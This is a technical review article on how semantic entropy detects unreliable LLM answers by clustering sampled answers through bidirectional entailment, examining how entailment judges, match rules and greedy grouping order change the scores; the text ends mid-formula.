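# Bidirectional entailment clustering of sampled answers and its dependence on the entailment judge

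## Why sampled answers are grouped by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a large language model is about its answer to a question. A researcher asks the model the question several times, sorts the answers into groups by meaning, and computes how widely they spread over the groups. The score is low when nearly all the answers fall into one group and high when they spread over many. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure and a sorting method, bidirectional entailment clustering, in which a second model compares answers two at a time.

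The main use is to catch unreliable answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the measure to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning another random seed would have produced a different one. Asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly name KRAS G12D on the next. Software that measures this variation can decline to answer when the answers vary too much, or look up the information first. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes in passing, so a low score is evidence that the answers are consistent, not that they are true.

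### Variation in wording

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random draw picks one of them. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, so the obvious way to measure the model's uncertainty is to take the entropy over whole answers.

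If entropy is computed over exact wordings, "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" are separate outcomes. A model that divides its probability between them is "not uncertain in any important sense", as Kuhn and colleagues put it, yet it gets the same entropy as a model that divides its probability between Paris and Rome. This overstatement of uncertainty grows with the number of ways to phrase an answer, so subtracting a constant can't correct it. A question that invites a full sentence looks harder than one that invites a single word, regardless of what the model knows about either.

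Ignoring the wording of answers seems to lose little information about whether they are correct. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed and found that it correlated only weakly with correctness.

### Entailment in both directions

Grouping answers by meaning rather than wording requires a test for when two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute what meaning is, and they adopt a practical criterion that two sentences mean the same thing if each entails the other. A entails B if B must be true given A, or if people would normally take B to be true given A.

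The second half of that definition is looser than logical implication. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) quotes the standard definition in language processing, under which a text entails a hypothesis if people reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The paper adds that this includes whatever readers assume from their knowledge of the world. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, specify a reader who trusts the first text. Kuhn and colleagues describe entailment as logical implication, but the classifier they use learned the relation from examples that crowdworkers wrote, so in practice the looser sense applies.

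Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling an ordered pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, with one of three labels. The annotation guidelines in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) define them plainly:

- **Entailment:** if the premise holds, the hypothesis must hold too.
- **Contradiction:** if the premise holds, the hypothesis cannot.
- **Neutral:** the premise leaves the matter open.

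*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) illustrates the task with photo captions. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors". The first caption is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", since the dogs may be old and there may be no stick. "The dogs are asleep" would contradict that first caption.

The classifier in Kuhn and colleagues' experiments was trained on a later and more varied collection of 433,000 pairs, drawn from ten genres of American English and described by Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Crowdworkers read a line of text and, using the line and their knowledge of the world, wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.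 Williams and colleagues collected five labels for each pair in the test and development portions. All five agreed on only 58.2% of the pairs, though an individual label matched the majority label 88.7% of the time. One disputed pair was "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The majority labelled it neutral, but one annotator chose entailment, which is a defensible reading. Some apparent errors by an entailment classifier therefore reflect disagreement among people.

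Entailment can hold in one direction but not the other. Another pair from the same collection has the premise "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" and the hypothesis "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11". All the annotators chose entailment. If the two are swapped, the label should change to neutral, because the shorter sentence gives no time. A one-way test would therefore equate a detailed claim with a vague one. Bidirectional entailment prevents this by requiring entailment in both directions. The idea was established well before language models; Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis had already described paraphrase in those terms.

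The test groups two answers together only if each entails the other, so a neutral verdict in either direction separates them just as a contradiction does. "In 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" therefore go in different groups, as do "in 1998" and "in 2003".

The sorting requires the test to define an equivalence relation, which is reflexive (every answer is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if A is equivalent to B, then B is to A) and transitive (if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is to C). Any such relation divides a set of answers into classes, with each answer in exactly one class. Sameness of meaning has all three properties. Requiring entailment in both directions guarantees that the test is symmetric, but a classifier's verdicts can still violate transitivity.

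### The question is part of the comparison

"Paris" on its own entails nothing, because a name makes no claim that could be true or false. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it makes the same claim as "The capital of France is Paris", so each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues therefore attach the question to both answers before giving them to the classifier. Farquhar and colleagues do the same with their classifier, and when they use a general-purpose language model instead, they state the question in the prompt.

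Besides completing fragments, the question fixes what "it" refers to in "It's Paris", and it ought to determine how much detail matters. Farquhar and colleagues report a case where the grouping depended on too much detail. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The procedure put these answers in different groups and flagged a confabulation, although they did not conflict. The grouping was correct under a strict reading of bidirectional entailment, since the year does not entail the day, but it was a mistake for someone who only wanted to know when the service started.

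### The formula and the Paris example

A group of answers that the procedure treats as having one meaning is a cluster. The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in it,

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x),$$

and semantic entropy is the entropy over clusters instead of over answers:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?" Both sets have the same probabilities, and the logarithms are natural.

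| Answers and their probabilities | Cluster probabilities | Entropy over answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In the first row every answer is its own cluster, so grouping changes nothing. The three terms $-p \log p$ are 0.347, 0.367 and 0.230, which add up to 0.94. In the second row "Paris" and "It's Paris" share a cluster with probability 0.9, which contributes 0.095. London still contributes 0.230, and the total is 0.33. Without grouping, the entropy is 0.94 for both models, even though the second is close to certain and the first is nearly guessing between two cities.

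Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so the formula's value has to be estimated from a sample of $M$ answers. Farquhar and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster and rescale so that the clusters sum to one. (The 2023 version averaged $-\log p$ over the clusters found, counting each cluster once.) They also divide each answer's log-probability by its length, because length alone makes an answer less probable, and they admit that this step has little theoretical backing.

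The discrete form avoids token probabilities altogether, which makes it usable with models that expose only their text. A cluster's probability is simply its share of the samples:

$$p(C_i \mid x) \approx \frac{|C_i|}{M}.$$

Five samples of "Paris", four of "It's Paris" and one of "London" again give a discrete score of 0.33. The score ranges from zero, when all answers share a cluster, to $\log M$, when each has its own, which is about 2.30 for ten samples. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides by that maximum so that scores from different sample sizes share a scale from 0 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete form performs about as well as the form that uses token probabilities.

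### False splits and false merges

The judge is the model that decides whether one answer entails another. It may be a classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI) or a prompted language model. It can make a false split, separating two answers that mean the same thing, or a false merge, grouping two answers that differ in meaning.

A short calculation gives the direction of each error. Merging two clusters with probabilities $p$ and $q$ lowers the entropy by

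$$p \log\frac{p+q}{p} + q \log\frac{p+q}{q},$$

which is positive whenever both clusters have some probability. Splitting a cluster into the same two parts raises the entropy by the same amount. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.4$ the change is 0.62, the gap between the two rows of the table before rounding. A judge that failed to recognize "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer would report 0.94 for a model that deserves 0.33. A judge that took Paris and Rome for the same answer would make the opposite mistake, and report 0.33 for a model that deserves 0.94. The sotorasib example shows why false merges are the more dangerous error for anyone hunting confabulations: the right and wrong answers there differ by one letter, and a judge that overlooks the letter erases the very scatter that the score should detect.

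A split alone raises the score and a merge alone lowers it, but an answer placed in the wrong cluster involves both errors. It is separated from answers that share its meaning and grouped with answers that don't, so the net effect depends on the cluster sizes. Suppose nine of ten answers mean Paris and one means London. Moving one Paris answer into the London cluster raises the discrete score from 0.33 to 0.50. If five answers meant Paris and five meant London, moving one across would lower the score slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67.

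Even a small error by the judge can distort the score. If ten answers all name the same city and the judge wrongly puts one in its own cluster, the score rises from zero to 0.33, the same as if the model had actually named a different city once in ten tries.

### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually evaluate an uncertainty score by how well it separates wrong answers from right ones, commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one (*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025). Perfect separation gives 1, and chance gives 0.5. (Kuhn and colleagues print the definition with "correct" and "incorrect" swapped, but their results follow the usual convention.) Averaged over 30 combinations of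 task and model, Farquhar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for the entropy over token sequences. This is good evidence that grouping by meaning helps, but much weaker evidence that the groups are correct.

AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their size, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives as a reason for choosing it. If two wrong answers score 0.94 and 0.33 and two right answers score 0.33 and 0, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairings and ties in one, so the AUROC is 0.875 with ties counted as half. A false split that raises the right answer's score from 0.33 to 0.94 lowers the AUROC to 0.625, but the same error on the wrong answer that scored 0.33 raises it to 1. A mistake by the judge can therefore improve the AUROC, and a judge that inflates every score without changing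 their order does not affect it.

Semantic entropy also has no ground truth to check the score against, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* acknowledges. The paper uses the score from 100 samples as a stand-in when it tests estimates from ten. More samples reduce sampling error, but a judge still has to sort the answers by meaning. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, start from the premise that nobody observes the meanings, so the entropy has to come from a judge's verdicts on pairs of answers. Liang and colleagues likewise treat the rule for sameness as external to the answering model, and conclude that the resulting picture is "only as faithful as the implementation" of that rule. Researchers report semantic entropy as a property of the model that gave the answers, but a second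 model decides which answers count as different, which raises the question of how much each model contributes to the score.

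## How the clustering procedure works and which judges it uses

The judge affects the score only through its yes-or-no verdicts on pairs of answers. A short loop uses those verdicts to group the answers into clusters, and the entropy formula computes the score from the clusters. Two research groups can both report semantic entropy but measure different things if their loops compare different pairs, their judges receive different text, or they count different outputs as a yes.

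### The loop

The researcher first samples several answers to each question. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten per question and got the best results at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how often a model chooses tokens other than the most probable ones. Farquhar and colleagues also drew ten, at temperature 1, and asked for a complete sentence each time. Their judge compared sentences of about 96 characters, whereas many answers in the earlier experiments were single words or short phrases.

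The clustering then runs as follows:

1. The first answer opens a cluster and becomes its representative.
2. The loop takes the next answer and compares it with the representative of an existing cluster. The judge gives two verdicts, one on whether the representative entails the answer and one on whether the answer entails the representative.
3. If both verdicts are "entailment", the answer joins that cluster. If not, the loop tries the next representative.
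4. An answer that matches no representative opens a new cluster and represents it from then on.

Suppose the answers are, in order, "Paris", "Rome", "It's Paris", "The capital is Rome" and "London", and the judge makes no mistakes. "Paris" starts the first cluster. "Rome" doesn't match "Paris", so it starts a second. "It's Paris" matches "Paris" and joins the first cluster. "The capital is Rome" doesn't match "Paris" but matches "Rome", so it joins the second. "London" matches neither representative and starts a third cluster. The procedure compares six of the ten possible pairs.

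The procedure compares each new answer with only the first member of each cluster, so it never compared "The capital is Rome" with "It's Paris". This is enough if the judge's verdicts are transitive, because an answer that matches one member of a cluster then matches them all. Farquhar and colleagues say that any member would work and that they pick the first arbitrarily. Kuhn and colleagues concede that a classifier's verdicts are not strictly transitive and that the clusters might depend on the order of the comparisons, though they saw no noticeable problem when they inspected the output. The procedure cannot correct such a problem because it is greedy, meaning that it places each answer once and never moves it.

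### What it costs

Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a verdict in both directions, so the worst case is 90 calls to the judge. That happens when all ten answers differ in meaning. If all ten agree, each of the nine later answers needs one comparison, which makes 18 calls. In general, $M$ answers that end up in $k$ clusters need at most

$$k(M-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. For ten answers that is 17 comparisons with two clusters and 30 with four.

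Few clusters is the normal case on easy questions. With ten answers per question, Kuhn and colleagues found these averages for their largest model:

| Dataset | Clusters when the model was right | Clusters when it was wrong | AUROC of the cluster count | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, questions about a supplied passage | 1.27 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA, trivia without a passage | 1.89 | 3.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

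On TriviaQA, the number of clusters alone separates wrong answers from right ones almost as well as the full score. This number comes entirely from the judge's verdicts and does not use the answering model's token probabilities, so a judge that splits or merges clusters too freely distorts most of the useful signal on that dataset.

Kuhn and colleagues say that clustering adds little computation, mainly because their judge is small. They report that it has 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest answering model has 30 billion, and that one comparison takes much less time than generating a single token. That argument fails when the judge is itself a large language model. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge answers from models with as few as 7 billion parameters. Scoring ten answers from a smaller model this way can take up to 90 calls to a commercial one.

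The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of five clarified versions of a question to separate the uncertainty that comes from a vague question from other kinds. In some experiments they did this with five fine-tuned models, then pooled and clustered all 250 answers. If no two meant the same, the loop would need 31,125 comparisons, but they reduced the number by first removing duplicate wordings. Because every model and clarification shares one set of clusters, a single wrong verdict can affect all the scores computed from the pool.

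Storing verdicts also saves calls. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) screened five language models for suspiciously uniform answers on sensitive topics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Clustering their 1,800 sets of six responses takes between 18,000 and 54,000 verdicts. Their program stores each verdict and reuses it when the same pair recurs in the same order.

### Where the printed versions disagree

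The steps above follow the prose descriptions. The pseudocode in Kuhn and colleagues' appendix differs in two places. It does not stop after a match, so an answer that has joined one cluster is still compared with the remaining representatives. The line that opens a new cluster also comes after the inner loop and is unconditional. According to a comment beside it, that line is for semantically distinct answers, but a program that followed the pseudocode as printed would run it for every answer.

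Ten answers that all mean Paris would then form ten overlapping clusters, with ten members, nine members, and so on down to one, because each answer would join every existing cluster and also open its own. After the cluster sizes are rescaled to sum to one, the discrete score would be 2.15, close to the maximum of 2.30, even though the model gave the same answer every time. The experiments can't have worked like this, since ten answers formed fewer than four clusters on average. Farquhar and colleagues also rule this out for their version by stating that an answer gets its own cluster only if it shares its meaning with no existing one.

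The missing condition is therefore a slip in the notation that has persisted. Ma and Yang (2025) needed semantic clusters to test a statistical method for estimating entropy, and *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* summarizes Farquhar and colleagues' algorithm in pseudocode with the same two features.

Stopping the loop at the first match makes no difference if the judge's verdicts are perfect. The representatives of two clusters have already failed to match each other, so an answer that matched both would violate transitivity. With a real judge, an answer can match both, so the procedure needs a rule for that case.

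Min and colleagues organize the loop the other way round. Their loop takes the first answer without a cluster, makes it a representative, and compares it with later answers. In the text, they write that it is compared only with answers that have no cluster yet, and that assignments never change. A loop that works this way gives exactly the same clusters as stopping at the first match. But their pseudocode does not check whether an answer already has a cluster, so a later representative can take over an answer that belongs to an earlier one.

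Suppose a model answers a question about a launch date six times, giving "1 October 1998" twice, then "autumn 1998" once, then "October 1998" three times. Suppose also that the judge treats "October 1998" as equivalent to each of the other two answers, but does not treat those two as equivalent to each other. These verdicts are the same in every row below.

| What happens to an answer that matches two representatives | Cluster sizes | Discrete score |
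|---|---|---|
| It stays with the earlier one | 5 and 1 | 0.45 |
| The later one takes it over | 2 and 4 | 0.64 |
| It counts in both, after rescaling | 5 and 4 | 0.69 |

The damage to Min and colleagues' own screening is probably limited. They treated a low score as the warning sign and set the threshold at 0.3. With six responses, the smallest score above zero is 0.45, so a model scores below that threshold only if all six responses are in one cluster, and both versions of the loop agree on when that happens. The choice of loop could still matter indirectly, because they compare models using an answer from each model's largest cluster, and which cluster is largest can depend on the loop.

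The same arithmetic explains a result they present as a sign of robustness. They flagged 14 cases at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, 17 at 0.5 and 0.6, and 25 at 0.8. Six responses can't produce a score between zero and 0.45, so moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 could not have changed the count. A judging error could have changed it, because one false split among the six responses lifts the score from zero to 0.45 and removes the flag at those thresholds. Since each response could run to 1,000 tokens, six of them would rarely entail one another under a strict reading, so a unanimous cluster presumably means that GPT-4o-mini overlooked differences in detail.

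Released code is a better starting point for reproducing a published score than the printed loop. Kuhn et al. and Farquhar et al. both made their code public.

### What an entailment classifier receives

Kuhn and colleagues use DeBERTa-large, a language model, as the judge. Its developers fine-tuned it for natural language inference on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that Williams and colleagues described. To compare "Paris" with "It's Paris", the program builds two strings, "What is the capital of France? Paris" and "What is the capital of France? It's Paris". It joins them with a separator and runs the classifier on the result, then swaps their order and runs it again.

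Kuhn and colleagues leave some doubt about what text precedes each answer in the judge's input. Their pseudocode uses the symbol $x$, which elsewhere in the paper stands for everything the answering model was given, and on CoQA that would include a whole paragraph of supporting text. In the prose, they first describe joining "the context" to each answer, but then describe the actual input as two question and answer pairs joined together. The later implementations that give the judge any context give it only the question.

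This input differs from the classifier's training data. The MNLI crowdworkers wrote single sentences about a situation, while here both texts begin with the same question and may end in a fragment. The repeated question also makes the two texts look alike even when the answers conflict. In the sotorasib example, the texts for the right and wrong answers would differ by only one letter.

For each input the classifier returns three numbers, $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The usual conversion to probabilities is

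$$p_E = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}},$$

and likewise for the other two labels. The researcher then has to decide how large $p_E$ must be to count as a yes.

### What a prompted language model receives

A general-purpose language model can also judge entailment if the researcher describes the task in a prompt. Farquhar and colleagues tell the model that it is evaluating answers to a question, give it the question, and list the two texts as Possible Answer 1 and Possible Answer 2. They then ask, "Does Possible Answer 1 semantically entail Possible Answer 2?" The model must respond with entailment, contradiction or neutral. A second call with the answers swapped tests entailment in the other direction.

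The prompt does not define "semantically entail" or include examples. The standard for how much detail matters therefore depends on the model, and switching models can change it even if the prompt stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues considered LLaMA 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this role and chose GPT-3.5, citing its agreement with human raters and its good detection results.

Others have copied the prompt almost word for word. Min and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o-mini, and Ma and Yang gave it to GPT-3.5 after adding the word "only" to the instruction about how to respond. Both versions include the question.

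A prompted model returns text rather than scores, so a program has to convert that text into a verdict. In Min and colleagues' pseudocode, the program lowercases the reply and checks whether it contains the word "entailment". This works if the model follows the instruction to reply with one label, but a reply such as "no entailment" would count as entailment.

### Which verdicts count as a match

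The strict rule requires the label "entailment" in both directions. With a classifier, this normally means that entailment scores highest of the three labels each time. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) state the rule in those terms in *Sample then Identify*. They used the clusters to measure how often a model that answers questions about videos repeats the same answer, rather than to compute entropy. They also noticed that equivalence may not carry over from one pair of responses to the next, so the frequencies may not add up to one, and they therefore rescale them.

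*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the classifier to give entailment a probability of at least 0.5 in both directions. The two rules often agree, but the threshold is harder to meet, because with three labels entailment can come first with a probability only slightly above one third. If the classifier assigns 0.45 to entailment, 0.40 to neutral and 0.15 to contradiction in both directions, the top-label rule puts the two answers together, but the 0.5 threshold keeps them apart. The threshold can't join answers that the top-label rule separates, unless entailment ties with another label at exactly 0.5.

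Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the rule for their experiment on biographies, treating two texts as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split the text into 150 factual claims, and generated six questions for each claim. For each question, they compared the original claim with three newly sampled answers. They relaxed the rule because DeBERTa, which gave the best results on their training data for this experiment, had slightly lower recall than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meaning that it missed more of the pairs it should have accepted.

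| The two verdicts | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment both ways | Same cluster | Same cluster |
| Entailment one way, neutral the other | Different clusters | Same cluster |
| Neutral both ways | Different clusters | Different clusters |
| Contradiction in either direction | Different clusters | Different clusters |

The relaxed rule suits this material because the original claim was a full sentence, while the prompt for the new answers asked for as few words as possible, such as only a name or a place. A full sentence often contains a detail that the short answer lacks, so entailment holds in only one direction. The rule would also have avoided the BSkyB mistake, since "1 October 1998" entails "1998" and the two don't contradict each other.

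The relaxed rule groups a vague answer with any specific answer that implies it, which the two-way test was meant to prevent. "In 1998" matches both "on 1 October 1998" and "on 3 March 1998", although the two dates contradict each other. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would therefore not always be transitive, although they would be under the strict rule, so the clusters can depend on which answer came first.

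### Published implementations compared

The table sets out the choices in seven publications. "Not stated" means that the description of the clustering step does not specify the point.

| Implementation | Judge | Question included? | Condition for a match | Length limit | Answers clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues, 2023 | DeBERTa-large, trained on MNLI | Yes, before each answer | Entailment label both ways | Not stated | 10 |
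| Farquhar and colleagues, 2024, sentences | GPT-3.5, prompted | Yes, in the prompt | Entailment label both ways | Not stated | 10 |
| Farquhar and colleagues, 2024, biographies | DeBERTa-large, trained on MNLI | Yes, before each answer | Entailment at least one way, no contradiction | Not stated | 3 and the original claim |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | DeBERTa-large, trained on MNLI | Yes, before each answer | Entailment scores highest both ways | Not stated | Varies with the chosen error rate |
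| Min and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | Yes, in the prompt | The word "entailment" in both replies | Not stated | 6 |
| Ma and Yang, 2025 | GPT-3.5, prompted | Yes, in the prompt | Entailment label both ways | Not stated | 10 |
| Bera and colleagues, 2026 | DeBERTa-v3-base | Not stated | Entailment probability of at least 0.5 both ways | Not stated | 5 and 20, scored separately |
| Vashurin and colleagues, 2026 | DeBERTa-large, trained on MNLI | Not stated | Entailment label both ways | 100 tokens per pair in some runs | Up to 250, pooled |

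All of these are called bidirectional entailment or cite the same two papers for it, yet two answers could easily share a cluster under one row and be separated under another. "1998" and "1 October 1998" share a cluster under the biography rule, but under the strict rule only if the judge is lenient. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" should match if the judge is given the question, but without it a correct judge has to separate them.

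Only the two most recent entries have descriptions that don't mention including the question in the entailment test. Bera and colleagues describe testing pairs of responses, and Vashurin and colleagues describe testing entailment between an answer and the representative of a class. Either group may have included the question without saying so. If they didn't, their judges were prone to false splits whenever the answering model mixed fragments with full sentences. The risk is smaller for Vashurin and colleagues because they fine-tuned several of their models to give short answers, which made that mixture less likely.

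Vashurin and colleagues also vary the length limit within their paper. In two sets of runs on AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, they capped the encoded pair at 100 tokens and cut the longer answer first. Two answers of 60 tokens would each keep a little under 50, and a difference that appeared only in the last few words would be cut before the judge compared them. Short answers fit within the limit, so it probably changed few verdicts. But they applied it to only some of their models, which adds an avoidable difference between runs that readers will want to compare.

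These details matter when a later paper uses semantic entropy as a baseline. Bera and colleagues attribute their baseline to Kuhn and colleagues and report an AUROC of 0.5951 for it, compared with 0.8123 for their own detector, which combines 31 measurements. Kuhn and colleagues had reported 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. The baseline differs from the original in its classifier, acceptance threshold, number of answers and possibly its use of the question. The answering model, the datasets (a mixture of seven) and the way of deciding which answers are correct also differ. Any of these differences could explain the lower figure, so the comparison is evidence against Bera and colleagues' implementation but much weaker evidence against Kuhn and colleagues' method.

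## Constructed examples: what happens when judgments are not transitive

In their main text, Kuhn and colleagues justify comparing each new answer with only one representative per cluster by noting that semantic equivalence is transitive. That is true of meanings, but the loop uses a classifier's judgments, which may not be transitive. They concede that order might matter because the test is slightly "soft" and sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so there may be no unique set of clusters.

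Although Kuhn and colleagues report that the equivalences usually look clear-cut on inspection, inspection can't reveal order dependence. It can catch a cluster whose members plainly differ, but the inspector sees the clusters from only one order, and those from another order might look just as reasonable. Someone who accepts "1 October 1998" and "October 1998" as one answer may well accept "October 1998" and "autumn 1998" too. To detect order dependence, a researcher has to rearrange the answers and run the loop again, or collect verdicts on all 45 pairs. The reassurance is also weaker at a temperature of 1.5, where Kuhn and colleagues found that many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the supplied passage and that only 61% of the 100 verdicts they checked by hand were correct.

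### Ten answers in three wordings

Take the launch-date question again, now with ten answers in the same three wordings:

- **A**, "1 October 1998", five times
- **B**, "October 1998", twice
- **C**, "autumn 1998", three times

The judge accepts a small loss of detail but not a large one, so it treats A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. Assume also that it treats identical answers as equivalent, that it gives the same verdict whenever it compares the same pair, and that each answer joins the first cluster it matches. The scores below use the discrete form.

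If B comes first, it represents the first cluster and every other answer matches it, so there is one cluster and the score is 0.

If A comes first, both Bs join it whenever they arrive, and the Cs form a second cluster. The sizes are 7 and 3, and the score is

$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611.$$

If C comes first, the Bs join the Cs instead and the As stand apart. Two clusters of 5 give $\ln 2 = 0.693$.

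In this example only the first answer matters. Under a random order it is A half the time, B a fifth of the time and C the rest, so the mean score is

$$0.5 \times 0.611 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.693 = 0.513.$$

A program that declines to answer when the score exceeds 0.5 would decline for four out of five orders and answer for the rest, even though the ten answers and the verdicts are the same. The model samples each answer independently, so the order of the answers carries no information about the model's uncertainty.

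The right score depends on which verdicts are wrong, and the verdicts alone can't settle that.

| What the wordings really mean | The judge's mistake | Correct clusters | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mean the same | Separating A and C | 10 | 0 |
| A and B mean the same, C differs | Equating B and C | 7 and 3 | 0.611 |
| B and C mean the same, A differs | Equating A and B | 5 and 5 | 0.693 |
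| All three differ | Equating A and B, and B and C | 5, 2 and 3 | 1.030 |

The loop can produce any of the first three scores, so the order of the answers in effect determines which verdict it overrules. It can never produce 1.030, which is the correct score for these dates under strict entailment. For someone who only wanted the year, the correct score would be 0.

### The same verdicts under other grouping rules

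Other rules turn the same verdicts into different clusters. Three of them are easy to run on the ten answers:

| Rule | Possible scores | Mean over random orders |
|---|---|---|
| An answer joins the first representative it matches | 0, 0.611, 0.693 | 0.513 |
| A later representative can take over an answer | 0, 0.611, 0.673, 0.693 | 0.528 |
| Connected components: any chain of matches merges | 0 | 0 |
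| Complete linkage: an answer joins the first cluster in which it matches every member | 0.611, 0.693 | 0.642 |

The pseudocode of Min and colleagues uses the takeover rule. When A comes first, Bs that arrive before the first C stay with the As, and Bs that arrive after it move to the Cs. The score now depends on where the Bs fall as well as on which answer comes first, and the rule has no benefit that offsets this.

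Connected components eliminate order dependence. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, use them to group a model's answers about medical images. Their program keeps the pairs that entail each other and applies union-find, which joins two groups whenever a member of one matches a member of the other. This requires judging every pair, so it always takes as many judgments as the usual loop does in its worst case.

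The risk is chaining, since a single B would be enough to merge five As with three Cs. Suppose a model splits its answers five and five between two conflicting claims. Twenty-five pairs then have one answer from each side, and one false match among them takes the score from 0.693 to 0. If each of those pairs had an independent 2% chance of a false match, this would happen about 40% of the time, though real errors aren't independent, because wordings repeat. In the usual loop, one false match with a representative moves one answer, and the score only falls to 0.673. Larger pools make such a link more likely. Gautam and colleagues pool a baseline answer with ten to fifteen answers to the clean image and an equal number to distorted versions of it, which makes 21 to 31 answers.

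They also filter contradictions to keep antonyms apart. How much this helps depends on where the filter acts. Discarding contradictory pairs would change nothing in the example, since A and C have no direct link to discard. Refusing to merge groups that contain contradictory answers would keep A and C apart if the judge labeled them contradictory, but the Bs would then stay in whichever group they were merged with first, so the result would again depend on order.

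The same trade-off came up earlier in work on translation. *Embedding Learning Through Multilingual Concept Induction* (2018) groups words that are translations of one another across many languages, and it rejects connected components because they "impose transitivity where it does not hold naturally". It starts instead from cliques, sets in which every member is linked to every other, the condition that complete linkage enforces. On the ten answers, complete linkage always keeps A and C apart. The Bs join whichever of the two arrives first, so the result still depends partly on order, but the range of scores shrinks from 0.693 to 0.082.

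Complete linkage is more vulnerable to false splits. If ten answers all mean the same thing, all 45 pairs have to match for the answers to share a cluster, whereas the usual loop needs only the nine matches with the first answer. With an independent 2% chance of a false split on each pair, complete linkage would break up the cluster about 60% of the time and the usual loop about 17%. The translation paper relaxes its own rule for this reason, adding a word to a clique if it has links to at least 60% of the members. With a similar tolerance, the clusters in the example would again depend on the order of the answers. A C could join a group of two Bs and an A, where it matches two of the three members, but not a group of one B and one A.

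*Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) also compares each new answer with the existing responses rather than with a single cluster member, then assigns it to a cluster by a probabilistic rule. The choice of representative no longer determines the assignment alone, but the method still processes answers one at a time.

### Revising clusters after the first pass

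Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, address a different weakness of the greedy loop, which is that it never moves an answer after placing it. Their program first groups identical answers, then merges pairs whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) have a cosine similarity above 0.92. It uses an NLI classifier for the remaining pairs. In strict mode, a pair merges if its entailment probabilities in the two directions average at least 0.8 and neither contradiction probability is too high. In loose mode, a high entailment probability in one direction is enough.

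The program then reconsiders pairs close to the threshold. Each pair inside a cluster has a cost of

$$1 - (0.3 \times \text{similarity} + 0.7 \times \text{entailment}),$$

and each pair in different clusters has a cost of

$$1 - 0.7 \times \text{contradiction}.$$

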